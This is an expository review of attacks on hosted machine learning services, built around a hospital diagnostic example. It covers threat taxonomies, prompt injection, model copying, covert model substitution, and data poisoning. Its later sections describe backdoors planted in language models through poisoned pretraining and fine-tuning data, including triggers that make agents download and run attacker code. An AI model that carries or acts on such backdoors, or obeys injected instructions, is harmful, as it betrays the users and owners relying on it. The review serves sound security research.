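# Threats to machine learning as a service: integrity and confidentiality attacks at training and inference time

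## Who takes part in a machine learning service and what can be attacked

In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), one company trains or runs a machine learning model on its own computers and customers reach that model over a network. A customer might upload medical records and get back a model that predicts diagnoses, or send a photograph to somebody else's model and get back the name of the object in it. Customers usually choose MLaaS because of cost. According to *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* (2020), a review of research on attacks against such services, small businesses and individuals cannot afford the specialised processors needed to train a large neural network, so they pay firms such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon to do it.

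Renting a machine learning service creates security risks. The customer cannot watch the computation, the company that runs it can usually see the customer's data, and strangers may have access to the same model or machine. A security analysis therefore starts with a threat model, a statement of what needs protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can see and do.

### How a hosted model is trained and queried

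A model is a function h(x, θ), where x is an input, such as a scan, and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *SoK*, an early attempt to organize the field's findings, divide a model's life into two phases. At training time, a learning algorithm compares the model's outputs with the expected outputs in the training data and adjusts θ to reduce the difference. At inference time, θ stays fixed and the model computes outputs for new inputs. Some systems, however, keep learning from the inputs they receive, so an attacker who can send queries can also slowly change the model.

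In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) examined several of the first commercial services, including Amazon Machine Learning, Google's prediction service and the start-up BigML. A customer uploaded a data set, the provider trained a model on it, and the model then answered queries through a web interface. BigML let customers choose the type of model and download the result. Amazon and Google chose the type themselves and kept the models on their own servers, and Google did not disclose which algorithm it used. All of these services returned confidence values along with the predicted label, typically the probability that the model assigned to each possible label.

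Google and BigML also let a customer charge other people for predictions. Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, while 1,000 queries on BigML cost $0.10 to $5, depending on the subscription. Selling predictions gives a model's owner a commercial secret to protect from the people who pay to use the model.

Services built on large language models are organized differently. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which the provider hosts a model that it owns or licenses and software developers build applications on top. The developer's application combines standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, documents fetched from elsewhere and the output of software tools. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text, so nothing in the format separates instructions from data. Many customers also share one running system,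 which processes their requests in batches, stores parts of earlier requests to save work and bills by the token, a word or fragment of a word. With some providers, customers can still contribute to training by uploading examples for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

### The parties

A hospital can serve as a running example. It has thousands of scans from past patients, along with the doctors' final diagnoses, and a partner laboratory contributes more. The hospital uploads everything to a cloud provider, which trains a diagnostic model. The hospital owns the model, keeps it on the provider's servers and charges clinics for each prediction.

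| Party | Part in the service | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Supplies training examples | The hospital and the partner laboratory |
| Trainer | Writes or runs the training procedure | The provider, or a contractor the hospital hires |
| Model owner | Holds the rights to the finished model | The hospital |
| Provider | Operates the service | The cloud company |
| Customer | Sends training data or queries and relies on what comes back | The hospital during training, the clinics afterwards |
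| People described in the data | Appear in training records or queries | Patients of the hospital and the clinics |
| Outside content source | Writes text that an application fetches and passes to the model | A medical website, if the hospital adds a language model that looks things up |
| Other customers on the same machines | Share processors, memory or stored requests | A retailer whose jobs run on the same server |
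| Network observer | Sees encrypted traffic go past | Somebody with access to a clinic's internet connection |

One organisation often fills several of these roles, and the security problem depends heavily on which roles are held by different parties. If the hospital trained the model on its own machines, from its own records, for its own doctors, it would fill most of the roles in the table. Outsourcing divides the roles, sometimes in unexpected ways. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021), in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, point out that when a company sends its model to run on a customer's device, the customer becomes the platform provider, and the model owner now has to worry about a machine the customer controls. Language model services add resellers, who relay queries to a provider further up the chain. Zhou and colleagues note that a reseller's customer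 cannot check which model produced an answer without some extra mechanism.

Patients are in the weakest position because they have no contract with the provider and may not know that the service exists. *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models Deployed in the Government* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the people and bodies that supply training data, such as private citizens and patients, from the users of the finished model, such as hospitals. This distinction is useful because a clinic wants correct answers, while a patient whose scan was used for training wants the model to reveal nothing about that scan, however good its answers are.

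### What there is to attack

The assets fall into four groups: training data, the model, queries and results. Training data often contains the most sensitive material. The model consists of its architecture (the layers and their connections) and its parameters, and it can represent years of data collection and expensive expert work. Queries also carry private information, since a clinic that asks about a scan has to send the scan. Results need protection because a diagnosis, for example, is private and someone will act on it. Duy and colleagues would add the training program, because it contains the provider's or the owner's methods. In language model services, system prompts have become a similar trade secret.

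Computer security specialists have long classified harms to such assets under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) gives the textbook definitions. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means that nobody can modify data or systems without authority, or at least not without detection. Availability means that the service works when people need it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that machine learning researchers often say "privacy" where other security specialists say "confidentiality". These researchers use the word for leaked model parameters as well as leaked personal records.

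Availability fits a model less neatly than integrity and confidentiality do. For a clinic, it depends on the whole service, including the network, servers and software around the model. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the example of a model that watches a computer network for intruders. If an attacker can corrupt the model's judgements, the network may go down. Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, as a way to attack both availability and integrity. A diagnostic model has an integrity problem if it errs on a few chosen patients, but it is effectively out of service once it errs on nearly everybody.

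### Two senses of integrity

The integrity of a hosted model includes whether an attacker can control its answers. The textbook definition doesn't cover this, because it comes from protecting messages and files, where a checksum can reveal any change. Suppose an attacker slightly alters a scan before a clinic uploads it, so that the hospital's model reports a tumour as healthy tissue. The provider ran the right model correctly on exactly the input it received, but the wrong answer it returned was the one the attacker wanted.

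The provider could secretly replace the hospital's model with a smaller one that costs less to run. The smaller model may be quite accurate, so a clinic could receive a hundred correct diagnoses without noticing that it isn't getting the model it paid for.

The first case is a failure of behavioural integrity, which a model has when it gives the outputs its owner intended, even on inputs or training data that an attacker has shaped. The second is a failure of service integrity, which requires the provider to run the computation it sold and to bill for it correctly. Zhou and colleagues put service integrity in the form of two conditions that must hold for every query x:

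D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(x) = π(τ(x))

M is the model named in the contract and S is the system that actually serves the request. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so S(x) and M(x) are probability distributions over complete outputs, and D is an agreed measure of the distance between them. The small allowance ε covers harmless numerical differences caused by different hardware or by batching requests. In the billing condition, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually consumed, π is the published price function and c(x) is the amount billed. Covert substitution breaks the first condition and a false token count breaks the second, and a customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect either.

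A safeguard for one sense of integrity can give no protection to the other. If someone had corrupted the training data, the provider could prove that it ran the hospital's exact model, and the model would still be corrupted. Researchers have also studied behavioural integrity far more than service integrity. Among 120 studies of language model services, Zhou and colleagues counted 53 on behavioural integrity and 7 on service integrity. The true gap is probably wider, because they tried to collect all the work on service integrity but only sampled the work on behavioural integrity.

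### Grades of trust

What counts as a threat depends on whom the victim trusts. A trusted party does its job and keeps the secrets it holds. An honest-but-curious party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. A malicious party may depart from the procedure in any way, for instance by sending false results.

Most methods for training on protected data assume the middle grade, an honest-but-curious cloud provider, according to *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms* (Sharma and Chen, 2020). Such a provider might snoop on storage and computations, but it delivers a correct model. A few methods allow for a more active provider, such as one that inserts crafted records or secretly reruns the algorithm on one person's data, but even these assume that the finished model is sound. Some designs split the work between two providers and assume that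 they do not collude, because the protection fails if they do. The honest-but-curious assumption seems to fit an employee who browses patient records much better than a reseller who profits from serving a cheaper model.

Cloud companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a processor ordinarily has to work on the data in readable form, so encryption alone does not remove the need to trust the company. A trusted execution environment is hardware that protects data during processing by isolating the computation from the machine's operator. Remote attestation is a signed statement from that hardware about which software it is running. With both, the hospital could check the training program before releasing any records to it, but it would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

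Trust also varies between pairs of parties. In *Citadel* (2021), several data owners help to train a model that belongs to someone else. Neither the data owners nor the model owner trust the cloud on which the training runs. The design assumes that they are honest-but-curious towards each other. The data owners may collude to obtain the model, and the model owner may want the training data for illicit use. All of them trust the isolating hardware, its attestation service and the standard machine learning software. The design does not try to stop the model owner from working out whether a particular record was in the training set.

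### Four threats to the hospital's service

With parties, assets, phases and grades of trust in hand, it is possible to state a threat precisely enough to argue about it. Four examples:

- During training, a malicious partner laboratory harms the hospital by mislabelling some of the scans it contributes, which damages the behavioural integrity of the model.
- During training, a curious employee of the provider harms the hospital's patients by copying their records, which breaches the confidentiality of the training data.
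- At inference time, a malicious provider harms the clinics by answering their queries with a cheaper model than the one they pay for, which breaches the service integrity of the results.
- At inference time, a malicious clinic harms the hospital by sending enough queries to build a working copy of its model, which breaches the confidentiality of the model.

Some of these attacks are threats only to certain participants. The copied model costs the hospital its income, but the other clinics lose nothing directly and might welcome a cheaper competitor. Whether the provider is harmed depends on its prices. Tramèr and colleagues observe that a provider may recover the cost of training through later query fees, in which case a customer who copies a model and leaves has cheated the provider too. Papernot and colleagues show that confidentiality in general also depends on whose interests are at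 stake. An owner who distrusts users wants to keep the model secret, while users who distrust the owner, as is common in medicine, want to keep their data private.

Researchers in different areas have tended to fix these roles in advance. Zhou and colleagues find that researchers working on cryptographic protection assume a curious provider, whereas those working on model copying assume that a malicious user attacks the provider. Researchers working on prompt injection, in which text placed in a language model's input acts as an instruction, assume an innocent user and a malicious third party. A defence designed against one of these attackers may therefore do nothing against another, even when both threaten the same service.

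An attacker can cause more than one kind of harm. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a model through its query interface, then studies the copy to design inputs that the original will get wrong. In the hospital's case, the clinic that broke the model's confidentiality would also have gained the means to break its behavioural integrity. Copying the model could also expose information about patients. Tramèr and colleagues found that some types of model incorporate individual training records, so anyone who copies such a model also obtains information about those records.

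## How published taxonomies and standards classify the threats

The first researchers to classify attacks on machine learning were thinking about spam filters and network intrusion detectors, and they treated whoever ran the model as the victim. Later researchers added threats to confidentiality, then dishonest hosts, and eventually covered the commercial service as a whole. The schemes overlap, and the same word sometimes means different things in different schemes.

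### From spam filters to untrusted hosts

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks along three axes. Its running example is an intrusion detection system, which labels each network event as normal or as an intrusion.

- Influence: a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished model.
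- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of inputs, while an indiscriminate attacker is content with any error of a broad kind.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets an intrusion accepted as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable.

These definitions suit a detector, because an intruder normally wants it to make only one kind of mistake. They suit a diagnostic model less well, since someone committing insurance fraud might want a hospital's model to report a tumour in a healthy scan, and a single false alarm fits neither definition of a violation.

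*The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later used the scheme to survey published attacks and to guide new ones against SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which has the same title as the NIST guide, describes one of these attacks. The attacker sends the victim emails that contain a large part of the dictionary. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. The user may then switch it off. On the three axes, this attack is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability.

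The 2006 scheme had no category for confidentiality. Huang and colleagues added one, which they called privacy, for attacks that extract secret information from the learner. They also described the contest between attacker and defender as a game:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures, A(train) and A(eval), for corrupting the training data and the data that the finished model will see.
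3. H fits a model f to the corrupted training data.
4. The predictions of f on the corrupted evaluation data decide how well each side has done.

In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not use A(train). But the defender always runs H, so the game does not allow for a service operator who cheats. Huang and colleagues mention only in a footnote, as a separate line of research, that cloud computing can mean sharing data with untrusted parties.

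Papernot and colleagues, whose survey first appeared in 2016, classified attacks by whether they occur during training or inference and by whether they target confidentiality, integrity or availability. Phase differs slightly from influence, because someone who copies the training data during training acts in that phase but changes nothing. Papernot and colleagues count such copying as the weakest attack on training, since it lets the attacker build a substitute model to practise on. They then set training-time confidentiality aside because it depends on who can access the computer that holds the data, which they regard as a traditional access control problem. That is reasonable for a company that trains on its own machines, but it leaves out a central threat to the hospital, whose provider has access to the patients' records by design. Their definition of confidentiality also covers only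 the model and its training data, so it excludes a scan that a clinic sends as a query.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field's first decade, presents a similar grid. Its columns are integrity, availability and confidentiality, and its rows are the data the attacker can manipulate, either training or test data. Two cells are empty: confidentiality attacks through training data and availability attacks through test data. The first is empty largely because the paper defines confidentiality attacks as querying strategies that reveal information about the model or its users, and these strategies require a trained model.

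Attacks that fit both empty cells are still possible. Huang and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker who controls some training examples might use them to make the model reveal information about the others, and a dishonest trainer can hide patients' records inside the finished model. For the other cell, Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks, in which someone with ordinary query access slows a model down by sending inputs that take unusually long to process.

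*Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) reviews the use of trusted execution environments for machine learning and considers the threat of a dishonest host. The attacker controls the operating system of the machine that runs the model, and can read or corrupt the machine's memory, files and running programs. This attacker may be the provider itself or someone who has broken into its systems, and may be merely curious or actively malicious. Active interference can be hard to notice. For example, Mo and colleagues cite an attack that lowers a model's accuracy just by controlling the order in which the machine runs the parallel parts of a program.

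They also separate training as a service from inference as a service, because the two can need different protection. During training, the hospital has to hide both its records and the changing parameters from the provider, since the parameters come to contain information about the records. During inference, what must be hidden from the provider depends on who owns the model. The hospital owns its model, so both the parameters and the clinics' scans need protection. If the provider owned the model, only the scans would.

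### The NIST guide

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) partly to give researchers and companies a common vocabulary. They classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

The type of system is either predictive, like the hospital's diagnostic model, or generative, like a language model. The stages are training and deployment. For both types, the attacker's objectives are to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. For generative systems, a further objective is misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions the owner has placed on the model's outputs.

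Capabilities describe what the attacker can access or control. For predictive models, this may include the training data, the model's parameters, the learning algorithm's source code and the inputs at test time. Being able to query the model is also a capability. An attacker who can add training examples but cannot choose their labels is more limited. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add control over resources, such as documents and web pages that the model reads while it runs.

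An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, meaning full knowledge of the system, to black-box, meaning little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. Biggio and Roli write full knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features the model uses, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. An attacker who lacks one of these can often estimate it, for instance by collecting similar data and training a substitute model. Biggio and Roli add that black-box attackers usually know more than the name suggests. Anyone who queries a model that recognises animals can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals. In a hosted service, what a party knows depends largely on its role. A clinic sees only the answers to its queries, while a provider that trains and stores the hospital's model without special protection can see all four components.

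Vassilev and colleagues explain that they list some classes of attack more than once in the NIST scheme because one technique can serve several goals. In the guide's index, prompt injection appears under all four objectives for generative systems. Indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives in a document or web page, appears under availability, integrity and privacy. For example, a hidden sentence on a medical website could make a hospital's language model stop answering, give bad advice or send a patient's details to an outsider.

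The guide also leaves out some threats that matter for a hosted model. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the underlying computer platform to traditional cybersecurity. For predictive models, it discusses only privacy attacks that happen after deployment, so confidentiality during training is again left out. Because the guide describes attackers by what they control, a dishonest provider is hard to place. A provider that swaps the hospital's model for a cheaper one controls the model, but the index has no entry for the swap.

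The current edition dates from March 2025, and NIST's web page for the guide listed no later one as of November 2026. In a June 2025 notice, NIST reported an error on a page of the attack index and said it would correct it in a future revision. The guidance is voluntary.

### A classification built around the service

Zhou and colleagues, writing in November 2026, start from the service instead of the model, though they consider only language models. They identify five trust boundaries, which are places where parties that distrust each other meet:

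- between a customer and the interface;
- between different customers whose requests share the same running system;
- inside the text that the model receives, between the developer's instructions, the user's message and material from third parties;
- between the customer and the provider, or any reseller in the middle;
- between the provider and its suppliers of data, models and software.

Current models have nothing that enforces the boundary inside the text.

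Zhou and colleagues describe six classes of adversary that cross these boundaries. A query-only user can send text and see the output. A customisation user can also upload data for fine-tuning. A content injector controls a web page, email or other document that the model will read. A side-channel observer measures the timing of a shared system or the size of encrypted packets. A provider or intermediary sees every prompt and output and decides how to run the model. A supply-chain attacker tampers with data, models or software before they reach the provider. The classes are not ranked by strength, and one person can belong to several. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model may also control the documents it retrieves.

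Zhou and colleagues then set six security goals: confidentiality of the model and the applications built on it, confidentiality of users and training data, behavioural integrity, service integrity, availability combined with cost, and accountability. Accountability means that people can trace outputs to their source and audit how the service behaves. Zhou and colleagues treat jailbreaks, in which a user prompts a model to break its owner's rules, as failures of behavioural integrity, while Vassilev and colleagues classify them under a separate objective, misuse enablement.

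Zhou and colleagues searched four databases for work up to June 2026 to find out where research effort has gone. They found 1,487 distinct records and kept 91 after reading the promising ones in full. They added 29 more by following citations and running extra searches on neglected topics. Of the resulting 120 studies, 52 are on attacks, 50 are on defences and 18 are measurement or benchmark studies. One author classified all of them, and another independently classified a random sample of 30. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 depending on the question, where 1 is perfect agreement.

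Behavioural integrity was the most common subject, covered by 44.2% of the studies. The confidentiality of users and data followed with 38.3%, then the confidentiality of models and applications with 20.8%. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together appeared in 13.3%. A study could count towards several goals.

The provider appears as an adversary in 20 of the 50 defences but in only 6 of the 70 attack and measurement studies. Three of those six are about recovering text from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a storage company holds to make documents searchable, and only two examine providers that misreport what they serve. Part of this imbalance arises because a provider can obviously read text that reaches it in readable form, so cryptographers can work on defences without first demonstrating the attack. It is much less clear how often providers substitute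 models or inflate bills, or how a customer would notice, so those questions need measurement.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at who can use each defence. Ten of the defences use cryptography or special hardware to protect against the provider, and customers cannot use them without its cooperation. Customers can use six other defences against the provider on their own. Five disguise or withhold sensitive parts of a prompt before the customer sends it, and the sixth statistically tests which model is answering.

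The review reports several limits to its figures. The collection is not exhaustive, depends on the search terms and choice of venues, and is least complete for 2025 and 2026. The figure of 44.2% is probably too low because the work on behavioural integrity was only sampled, and the counts for cost attacks and side channels are lower bounds. Classifying studies also took judgement, and the coders agreed least about whether a defence had faced attacks designed to beat it and about who could deploy it. The finding on the ten mechanisms still seems safe because it follows from how they work: a provider has to run its side of a cryptographic protocol or switch on the protected hardware. The percentages are weaker evidence about machine learning services in general because they leave out earlier work on services that predate language models.

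### The schemes in one table

Combined, these schemes classify each threat by the harm it does, the phase in which the attacker first interferes, and the party the victim wrongly trusted. The combinations for the hospital follow.

| Harm | Phase | Untrusted party | In the hospital's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural integrity | Training | Data contributor | The partner laboratory mislabels some scans |
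| Behavioural integrity | Training | Trainer | A contractor plants a backdoor, so that a small mark on a scan produces a healthy diagnosis |
| Behavioural integrity | Inference | Customer or outside content source | A clinic employee alters a scan, or a medical website carries hidden instructions |
| Service integrity | Training | Provider | The provider stops training early and bills for the full run |
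| Service integrity | Inference | Provider or reseller | A cheaper model answers the clinics' queries |
| Confidentiality | Training | Provider or trainer | An employee copies patients' records |
| Confidentiality | Training | Data contributor | The partner laboratory adds examples that make the model reveal more about the hospital's patients |
| Confidentiality | Inference | Customer | A clinic copies the model, or works out whether a certain patient's scan was in the training data |
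| Confidentiality | Inference | Provider, other customers or network observer | The provider reads a clinic's queries, or an outsider infers their content from timing or packet sizes |
| Availability and cost | Training | Data contributor | The partner laboratory corrupts so much data that the model is useless |
| Availability and cost | Inference | Customer or outside content source | Somebody feeds the model inputs that are slow and expensive to process |

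The rows can overlap. Prompt injection can cause three different harms, as the NIST index shows. A backdoor spans both phases, because the contractor plants it during training and it does nothing until somebody submits a marked scan. It is listed under training only because that is when the attacker first interferes. If the hospital paid for an honest training run, the contractor has also broken service integrity. No rule about phases can remove that overlap, because a single act has harmed the hospital in two ways.

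Longer attacks fall under several rows. Zhou and colleagues describe an application that reaches a language model through a reseller. Instructions on a web page take over the model and make it send the application's private text to the attacker. Meanwhile, another customer recovers the system prompt by timing the shared system, and the reseller switches to a cheaper model and overcounts tokens. Classifying each step is therefore better than looking for one row that fits the whole attack. Only 7 of the 120 studies span more than one layer of the service, and none tests how protections at different layers work together.

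The table is not exhaustive either. It leaves out suppliers further up the chain, who can harm the provider itself. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, a website where people share models, that found 91 malicious models containing code that runs when somebody loads them. They count such files as a threat to service integrity, although the attack resembles an ordinary computer break-in. The table also has no row for accountability. An attacker who learns to forge the statistical watermark that identifies a model's text can get the owner blamed for text the model never wrote, even if the model behaves correctly and leaks no personal data.

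The division between training-time and inference-time attacks is also less clear in services that change after deployment. A false document in a language model's reference library may influence answers for months without changing the model's parameters. This is by definition an inference-time attack, but cleaning it up is more like dealing with poisoned training data.

### Why availability and cost are often left out

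Researchers give several reasons for ignoring availability, which occupies the last two rows of the table. Papernot and colleagues consider it ill defined for a model in isolation, and find that attackers often use the same methods against it as against integrity. Mo and colleagues leave it out of their classification and suggest that it has attracted little attention because denial of service looks much the same for machine learning as for other software. Another reason is that they study trusted hardware, and the usual threat models for such hardware exclude denial of service. The hardware can hide a computation from an operator but cannot stop the operator from switching the machine off.

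These reasons are less convincing for language model services that charge by the token. Zhou and colleagues describe OverThink, an attack on reasoning models, which generate hidden working before they answer. The attacker puts decoy problems into a document that the application will retrieve. The model spends tokens solving them, then gives the same answer it would have given without them. On two sets of test questions, this slowed the models down by factors of up to 18 and 46. A filter that looks for floods of requests would probably miss the attack, because the number of requests does not change, and checking the answers would not reveal it. Whoever pays for the request, possibly the hospital, also pays for the extra tokens. None of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed addresses attacks on availability or cost.

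### What standards and law name

Zhou and colleagues compared their six goals with seven groups of standards and regulations. They rated a goal as covered if a document lists concrete threats or requirements for it, and as partly covered if the document addresses it only in general terms or under a related category.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, keeps a list of the ten main risks in language model applications. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, leaked system prompts, poisoned data and models, supply chain weaknesses, and applications with too much power to act. Another entry, unbounded consumption, covers both runaway costs and the copying of a model through its interface. Academic schemes normally classify copying as a breach of confidentiality,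 but OWASP groups it with other attacks that involve sending many queries, which is practical for developers deciding whether to limit queries.

ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques from the US research organisation MITRE, is more detailed, with separate entries for extracting information through a model's interface, extracting system prompts, prompt injection, jailbreaks, denial of service and "cost harvesting", among others. Like the OWASP list, it helps defenders recognise attacks but imposes no legal duty on them.

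Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This list matches the older academic categories fairly closely and omits cost attacks. Article 15 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but Article 55 requires adversarial testing and cybersecurity protection for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Zhou and colleagues therefore rate the Act as only partly covering confidentiality and behavioural integrity.

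Service integrity is the common gap. The documents that address it deal with malicious files and components from suppliers. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the seven groups requires a provider to let customers check which model answered them or whether their bill states the right token count. Selling one model and delivering another is presumably already a breach of contract, but a clinic can complain only if it can detect the breach.

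## Data contributors who poison the training set

The partner laboratory can damage the model's behavioural integrity by mislabelling scans, even if the provider is honest. Clinics then get wrong diagnoses, the hospital may have to withdraw a product it paid to build, and the provider may have to retrain the model and explain errors it did not cause. Customers who upload examples to a fine-tuning service are also data contributors and can poison a model in the same way.

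### How a bad example changes the model

Since training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the model's average error, an attacker who supplies a share p of the examples changes the quantity that training minimises to:

L(θ) = (1 − p) · L_clean(θ) + p · L_poison(θ)

L_clean is the average error on the honest examples. L_poison is the average error on the attacker's examples, and it is small when the model gives the answers the attacker chose. The algorithm treats both terms alike, so every example moves the parameters towards values that predict its label.

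How much a mislabelled example changes the model depends on how many similar examples are labelled correctly. Suppose 100 scans look nearly identical and all show a tumour, and the laboratory relabels one of them as healthy. The model minimises the usual measure of error on these scans by giving a tumour a probability of 99%, so its diagnosis stays the same. To reverse the diagnosis, the laboratory would have to relabel more than half of them.

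Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy has to outweigh honest examples across much of the data set. This takes many bad labels, and the hospital would probably notice the damage as soon as it tested the model on scans it trusted. Poisoning aimed at chosen inputs, such as one patient's scan, needs fewer bad labels and is harder to detect. An unusual scan has few honest examples like it, so a small number of bad labels can change the model's prediction for that scan while barely affecting overall accuracy.

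To plant a backdoor, the laboratory would put a small mark on some scans and label them all healthy. No clean scan carries the mark, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the attacker's rule, and training can make both error terms small at once. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests of such backdoors on simple classifiers, using small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The trigger worked on 96.7% to 100% of test images. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most 1.2 percentage points for the digits and fell by at most 3.3 for the clothing.

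A contractor who runs the training can plant a backdoor more directly than a data contributor can, and poisoning can also make it easier to find out whose records a model was trained on, as Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*.

### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack mainly by p, the share of the training data that is poisoned. By this measure, attacks on large language models seemed unlikely, because larger models need more training text and even 0.1% of a huge collection is more than most attackers could plausibly write.

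In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the poisoned share of the training data is the right measure. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

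Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic explains in its account of the work that someone could put such a trigger on a website so that models fail when they retrieve the page.

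To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly garbled output. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. At 250 documents, the effect was clearly weaker in the smallest model than in the others. At 500, the results for the four sizes largely overlapped.

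The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed number with the fixed share of 0.1% that earlier researchers had assumed.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
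|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model they tested. If success depended on the share of training data that was poisoned, the largest model would have required about 22 times as many documents as the smallest. The researchers conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives attackers more places to plant documents while the number they need hardly changes.

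They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface, so the pattern also holds in a commercial service where the attacker never sees the model's parameters.

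The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also did not show that the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

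### Tests of the result in 2026

The 161 fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall* (2026) support the emphasis on the number of poisoned examples, but with a much higher threshold. The runs tried to give a 4-billion-parameter model a hidden instruction to misuse software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Clean examples still helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

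Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied two of the open questions together, whether a backdoor can produce complicated behaviour and whether it survives later training. They poisoned pretraining text, then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen. In the most effective version, the trigger was a company's name in a folder path, which can appear in a user's request without the attacker's help.

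Larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the model with 4 billion parameters issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. Models with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, did so on 51.9% and 13.1% of prompts. In a single attempt, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time.

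But 250 poisoned documents had no success at any model size. In runs with a rarer trigger, 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study differ widely, so these results do not establish a new threshold. They do suggest that the 250-document figure applies to simple backdoors and not to every kind of attack.

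Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can make the poison take effect instead of diluting it. In an experiment reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026), a model that always answered in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the same model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and using 20 times as many of them raised the rate of German answers to at most 4%.

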